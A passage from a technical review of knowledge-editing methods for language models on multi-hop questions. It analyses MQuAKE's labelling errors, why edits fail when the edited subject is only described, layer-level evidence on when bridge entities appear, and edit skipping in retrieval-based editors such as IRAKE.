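Some of MQuAKE's expected answers are wrong when many edits are made at once, because an edit meant for one question can change the right answer to another. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that this happens in 998 of the 3,000 cases when all the edits are applied. *MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same count, along with 14 such cases when 100 cases are edited and none when only one is. The ROME and MEMIT scores above come from editing one case at a time, so these conflicts can't explain those scores.

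Another error matters more for those scores. Zhong and colleagues found 672 cases in which all three wordings of the question leave out part of the chain. One chain runs from the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion. The questions ask for Mohler's own religion. An edit to his employer should change the expected answer, but answering the question as worded doesn't require any information about his employer.

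Even so, these cases can't account for most of the failures, because they make up only 22.4% of the 3,000. If ROME failed all of them, its score on the remaining cases would be about 9.5% (7.4/0.776).

The corrections make more difference to methods that do well. Zhong and colleagues rewrote the questions, removed duplicates and hid any edit that conflicted with the question being scored. With 1,000 cases edited and the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna as the model, their own method, GWalk, scored 36.07% on the original data and 57.37% on the corrected data. An older method, MeLLo, barely changed (14.4% and 14.63%). The MQuAKE team has also released a corrected version of the 3,000 cases, which removes the conflicts between edits but, according to Zhong and colleagues, still has the incomplete questions.

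### How much the order matters

Zhang and colleagues compared the two orders directly. They took about 300 two-hop questions of each kind from MQuAKE and edited GPT-J with PMET. The results, in per cent, were:

| | Edited fact first | Edited fact second |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: unedited model, old answer | 50.62 | 41.72 |
| Questions: after PMET, new answer | 64.29 | 2.93 |
| Sentences to complete: unedited model, old answer | 20.31 | 18.63 |
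| Sentences to complete: after PMET, new answer | 43.37 | 4.60 |

The model used the edited fact well when the question named the fact's subject, but hardly ever when it had to identify the subject from a description. A larger test on all 3,000 cases suggests that the edits had no effect on questions that only describe the subject. In the 786 cases where the edits fall at the end of the chain, GPT-J gave the old answer 44.27% of the time before editing and 41.85% afterwards, and the new answer 7.00% of the time before and 6.52% afterwards.

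RippleEdits shows no such pattern. These are its two-hop scores for GPT-2 XL, in per cent, averaged over RECENT, RANDOM and POPULAR:

| Editor | Edited fact first | Edited fact second |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.9 | 37.7 |
| MEMIT | 35.3 | 39.1 |
| MEND | 17.0 | 13.6 |

The averages combine sets with very different scores. When the edited fact came second, MEMIT scored 46.2% on RECENT and 49.8% on RANDOM, but only 21.2% on POPULAR. When the new fact was in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 91.3%, 89.7% and 65.6% on the same three sets. It could evidently connect many descriptions with the names in the edits, unless it was just copying the new object from the prompt.

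In *SUIT*'s test on POPULAR, all three editors scored zero when the edited fact came second, including the two that passed every alias question. If the true success rate had been 21.2%, MEMIT's rate in the earlier POPULAR test, the chance of no successes in just 20 independent questions would be less than 1%. So the zeros are unlikely to be bad luck, unless filtering left very few questions.

It is unclear why GPT-2 XL did so much better in RippleEdits. RippleEdits' check on what the model knew before the edit can't explain the whole difference. Even if all of PMET's successes in Zhang and colleagues' test were on questions that GPT-J could already answer before the edit, PMET's score on those questions would be only about 7% (2.93/41.72).

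Another possible explanation is that some edits in RippleEdits also changed the model's answers about other entities. After the Prince edit, a model might answer "Nicholas Carminowe" when asked for the siblings of any record label's founder. Asking about the founder of Motown would be an easy check.

### A bridge entity that arrives too late

Zhang and colleagues think the second order fails because the bridge entity, the unnamed one in the middle of the chain, becomes available too late. One of their edits changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. PMET makes the change in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J's 28, at the last token of "Spain". But a prompt about the capital of the country where Barcelona is located doesn't contain the word "Spain". GPT-J has to derive it from "Barcelona", and may not do so until after layer 8.

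To find out when this happens, they used two-hop prompts that the unedited GPT-J could complete correctly. At each layer, they translated the hidden state at the end of the prompt into word probabilities. The bridge entity's name peaked in layers 15 to 17, and the final answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. When the prompt named the subject directly, the subject's name showed no such peak before the answer appeared.

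The curves show the layer at which each word's probability peaks but not how high it gets, because Zhang and colleagues rescaled each word's probability so that its lowest value across the layers became 0 and its highest became 1. If the probability of "Spain" rose from 0.1% to only 2%, the rescaled curve would still reach 1.

A second experiment tested whether the bridge entity affects the answer. The researchers altered the hidden state at the end of the prompt so that the bridge entity's name became as unlikely as the least likely word in the vocabulary. In layers 17 to 19, this lowered the probability of the right answer, but suppressing an irrelevant word had no significant effect. A related word such as "Portugal" would have been a stricter control, since its representation may also overlap with Madrid's.

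When they changed only the MLP outputs in the same way, this had an effect in layers 17 to 21. They conclude that GPT-J gets the capital from its early MLPs when the prompt names Spain, but from its later MLPs when it has to work out the country.

If they're right, the edit would miss the description even if the state at layer 17 represented Spain perfectly, just as it would miss an alias whose state forms too late.

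The model could then have one representation of Spain but two copies of the fact about its capital, one in the early layers and one in the later. All of Spain's names could lead to the early copy, so an edit there could change the answer for every alias without changing it for any description. AlphaEdit's scores in *SUIT*, 100% on aliases and zero when the edited fact came second, are what we'd expect in that case. Low scores on descriptions are therefore poor evidence that an entity's names have separate representations.

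### Evidence from unedited models

The back-copying experiment in *Hopping Too Late* gives some independent support for a timing explanation, because it used unedited models. Copying a later layer's state into an earlier layer corrected some answers, which suggests that in those cases the model had identified the bridge entity too late to look up the second fact.

The early read-outs of the bridge entity in the same work came from the end of the description, whereas Zhang and colleagues found their peak at layers 15 to 17 at the end of the whole prompt, so the two results may not conflict. GPT-J may identify Spain at the word "Barcelona" in an early layer, and attention may carry the result to the end of the prompt several layers later.

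If identification does begin early, an edit to layers 3 to 8 might still take effect at the last token of some descriptions. For example, GPT-J might link "Paisley Park Records" to Prince by layer 4 but not link a more obscure label to him until layer 12. The edit would then work for the first description and fail for the second.

Some models might answer without identifying the bridge entity. GPT-J could have learned from its training text that Madrid is the capital of Barcelona's country, as a single association between Barcelona and Madrid. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. We shouldn't expect an edit to Spain to change such an answer, however the model represents Spain. Their second experiment suggests that GPT-J doesn't always answer this way, because suppressing the bridge entity made the right answer less likely.

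The results with step-by-step reasoning fit the timing explanation less well. When the edits fall at the end of the chain, reasoning raised PMET's score only from 6.52% to 11.91%, and the model still gave the old answer 43.22% of the time. If lateness were the only problem, the edit should have worked as soon as the model wrote "Spain".

GPT-J isn't trained to follow instructions, so it may not have written out the bridge entity reliably. Or the edits may work on a short prompt but not in the middle of a longer text. Reading the model's reasoning would help distinguish these explanations. If GPT-J writes "Barcelona is in Spain. The capital of Spain is Madrid", it produced the bridge entity but the edit still failed.

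### Editing the later layers as well

Zhang and colleagues tested their explanation by adding a second edit. Their method, IFMET, first makes the usual PMET edit in layers 3 to 8, then edits layers 16 to 20 at the end of a two-hop prompt, such as one asking for the capital of the country where Barcelona is located. When the edits fell at the end of the chain, the share of new answers rose from 6.52% to 33.38% without step-by-step reasoning, and the share of old answers fell from 41.85% to 24.25%.

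Leaving out parts of the method showed that the later layers and the two-hop prompt were both necessary. These are results for GPT-J on a subset of MQuAKE, in per cent:

| Method | Multi-hop questions | Direct prompt | Unrelated facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMET | 15.94 | 88.21 | 78.60 |
| IFMET | 28.38 | 99.56 | 69.87 |
| Second edit in early layers | 15.07 | 99.56 | 70.31 |
| Second edit with a direct prompt | 17.69 | 100.00 | 77.71 |
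| Second edit only | 23.14 | 66.59 | 62.61 |

The second edit could also help show whether different descriptions lead to the same state. Suppose researchers make this edit using the description "the country where Barcelona is located" for Spain, and the model then answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship. The two descriptions share hardly any distinctive words, so the most likely explanation is that both lead to a similar state in the later layers.

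IFMET's improvement is some evidence of this, but the editing prompts may have been too close to the test questions. Zhang and colleagues built both from Wikidata facts and used only the kinds of relation that appear in MQuAKE. The evidence would be much stronger if the editing prompts excluded every description in the test set.

In the last row of the table, the edit uses only a description and the direct prompt uses the name, which makes it a kind of reverse alias test. The edit carried over to the name in 66.59% of cases and to 41.48% of reworded prompts, though the first score only compares the probabilities of two answers. The edit also damaged more unrelated facts than any of the other edits. Because it acts at the end of the prompt, after the words "capital city", it may partly change the answers to questions about capitals in general. Asking for the capital of Portugal after each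 edit would show how much of the 66.59% comes from this.

### When one edit leads to another

In some MQuAKE cases, the new answer in one edit is the subject of another. *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) gives an example with two edits. The first makes the music producer Lou Pearlman a citizen of India, and the second makes Taloga the capital of India. The question is about the capital of the country to which Pearlman belonged, so the right answer is Taloga.

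Suppose the second edit instead used "Bharat", another name for India. Even if the model reasons step by step, the first edit will probably lead it to write "Lou Pearlman was a citizen of India", which doesn't contain "Bharat". It would then answer "New Delhi", unless the second edit carries over from "Bharat" to "India".

Comparing the two versions would separate failures caused by the alias from failures caused by timing:

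| Name in the second edit | Direct question | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| India | Taloga if the model identifies India early enough | Taloga |
| Bharat | Taloga if it identifies India early enough and the edit carries over | Taloga only if the edit carries over |

If reasoning helps in the first version but not in the second, the alias is causing the failure. If it helps equally in both, the edit carries over between the names, and the direct question probably failed because the model identified India too late. Researchers would first have to check that the unedited model gives New Delhi as the capital under both names.

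MQuAKE may already contain accidental tests of this kind. *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (2024) describes a case in which one edit makes the singer Betty Carter a performer of instrumental rock, and another makes Norodom Sihamoni the head of state of the "USA". The question asks for the head of state of the country where Carter's genre originated. A model that reasons step by step may well write "the United States", so the edit made under "USA" has to carry over to that name. If it doesn't, the case counts as a multi-hop reasoning failure, even though the model followed the chain correctly.

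### Edits that a retrieval system skips

Many recent methods for multi-hop questions leave the model's weights unchanged and store the edits in an external memory. The model splits the question into smaller ones, and the system searches the memory for an edit that applies to each. This avoids the problem of late layers because the system writes out every intermediate answer. But the system still has to recognise when an edit applies to a question that is worded differently.

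GWalk, for example, stores each edit as a triple. It takes the subject from the question, searches for a stored subject with a similar embedding (a vector that represents the text's meaning), and looks for a matching relation. The answer becomes the subject of the next search. In the Pearlman example, the first search would return "India". If the second edit's subject were "Bharat", GWalk would find it only if the two names' similarity passed a fixed threshold. A lower threshold would catch more aliases, but it might also match "India" with "Pakistan". The locate-then-edit methods face a similar trade-off with their keys.

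Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied edit skipping, where a system misses a stored edit that it needs, in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition*. They attribute it partly to the many ways of expressing one fact and partly to a mismatch in size between the model's reasoning steps and the stored facts.

In one example, the memory contains an edit that makes Donald Trump the president of the United States, and the question is where the current First Lady was born. The model first generates the subquestion "Who is the First Lady?" No stored edit answers it, so the model relies on its old knowledge and gives the wife of the previous president. It would have found the edit if it had generated a subquestion about the president first and then one about his wife.

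The steps can also be too small. Another edit concerns the country where *Danse Macabre* was created. If the model generates a subquestion about who wrote the piece, followed by one about the writer's country, it never generates the question that the edit answers.

To reduce these errors, Liu and colleagues' method, IRAKE, searches the memory before splitting up the question. If it finds a relevant edit, it shows the model the question that the edit answers, as a guide for splitting the original one. It leaves out the edited fact because a statement that contradicts the model's own knowledge could disrupt the reasoning. If the guided steps don't lead to an edit, IRAKE tries again without the guidance.

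They tested it on the 2,002 MQuAKE cases that remain after removing the 998 with conflicts. These are the results for Llama 3 8B with one case edited at a time, in per cent. The weight-editing methods used step-by-step reasoning:

| Method | Right final answer | Every step as expected |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 15.27 | 6.47 |
| MEMIT | 17.97 | 7.23 |
| MeLLo | 36.57 | 11.30 |
| PokeMQA | 48.23 | 33.60 |
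| IRAKE | 65.30 | 46.30 |

MeLLo splits the question before searching its memory of edits. It missed nearly two-thirds of the answers, even though that memory held only the edits for the question being asked. IRAKE did much better, which suggests that many of MeLLo's failures come from splitting the question badly. IRAKE also uses records of similar questions it has already solved, so not all of the improvement comes from finding skipped edits.

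The second column is a reason to treat the first with caution, because about 25 points of MeLLo's score came from answers it reached by a route other than the expected one. Some of these routes may have been valid, but others may have led to the right answer by accident.

When the memory held the edits for all the cases at once, MeLLo fell to 14.33% and IRAKE to 55.24%. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing via Critic-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning* also describes systems that search one hop at a time as brittle, because a small retrieval error can spoil the rest of the chain.

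Edit skipping shows that a model can fail to use an edit even when it has all the facts it needs. Llama 3 has presumably learned that the First Lady is normally the president's wife, but that doesn't help if it never retrieves who the president is. Storing each edit under all of its subject's aliases would solve the problem with "Bharat" and "India", but not the one with the First Lady, because the question about her doesn't mention the president by any name.
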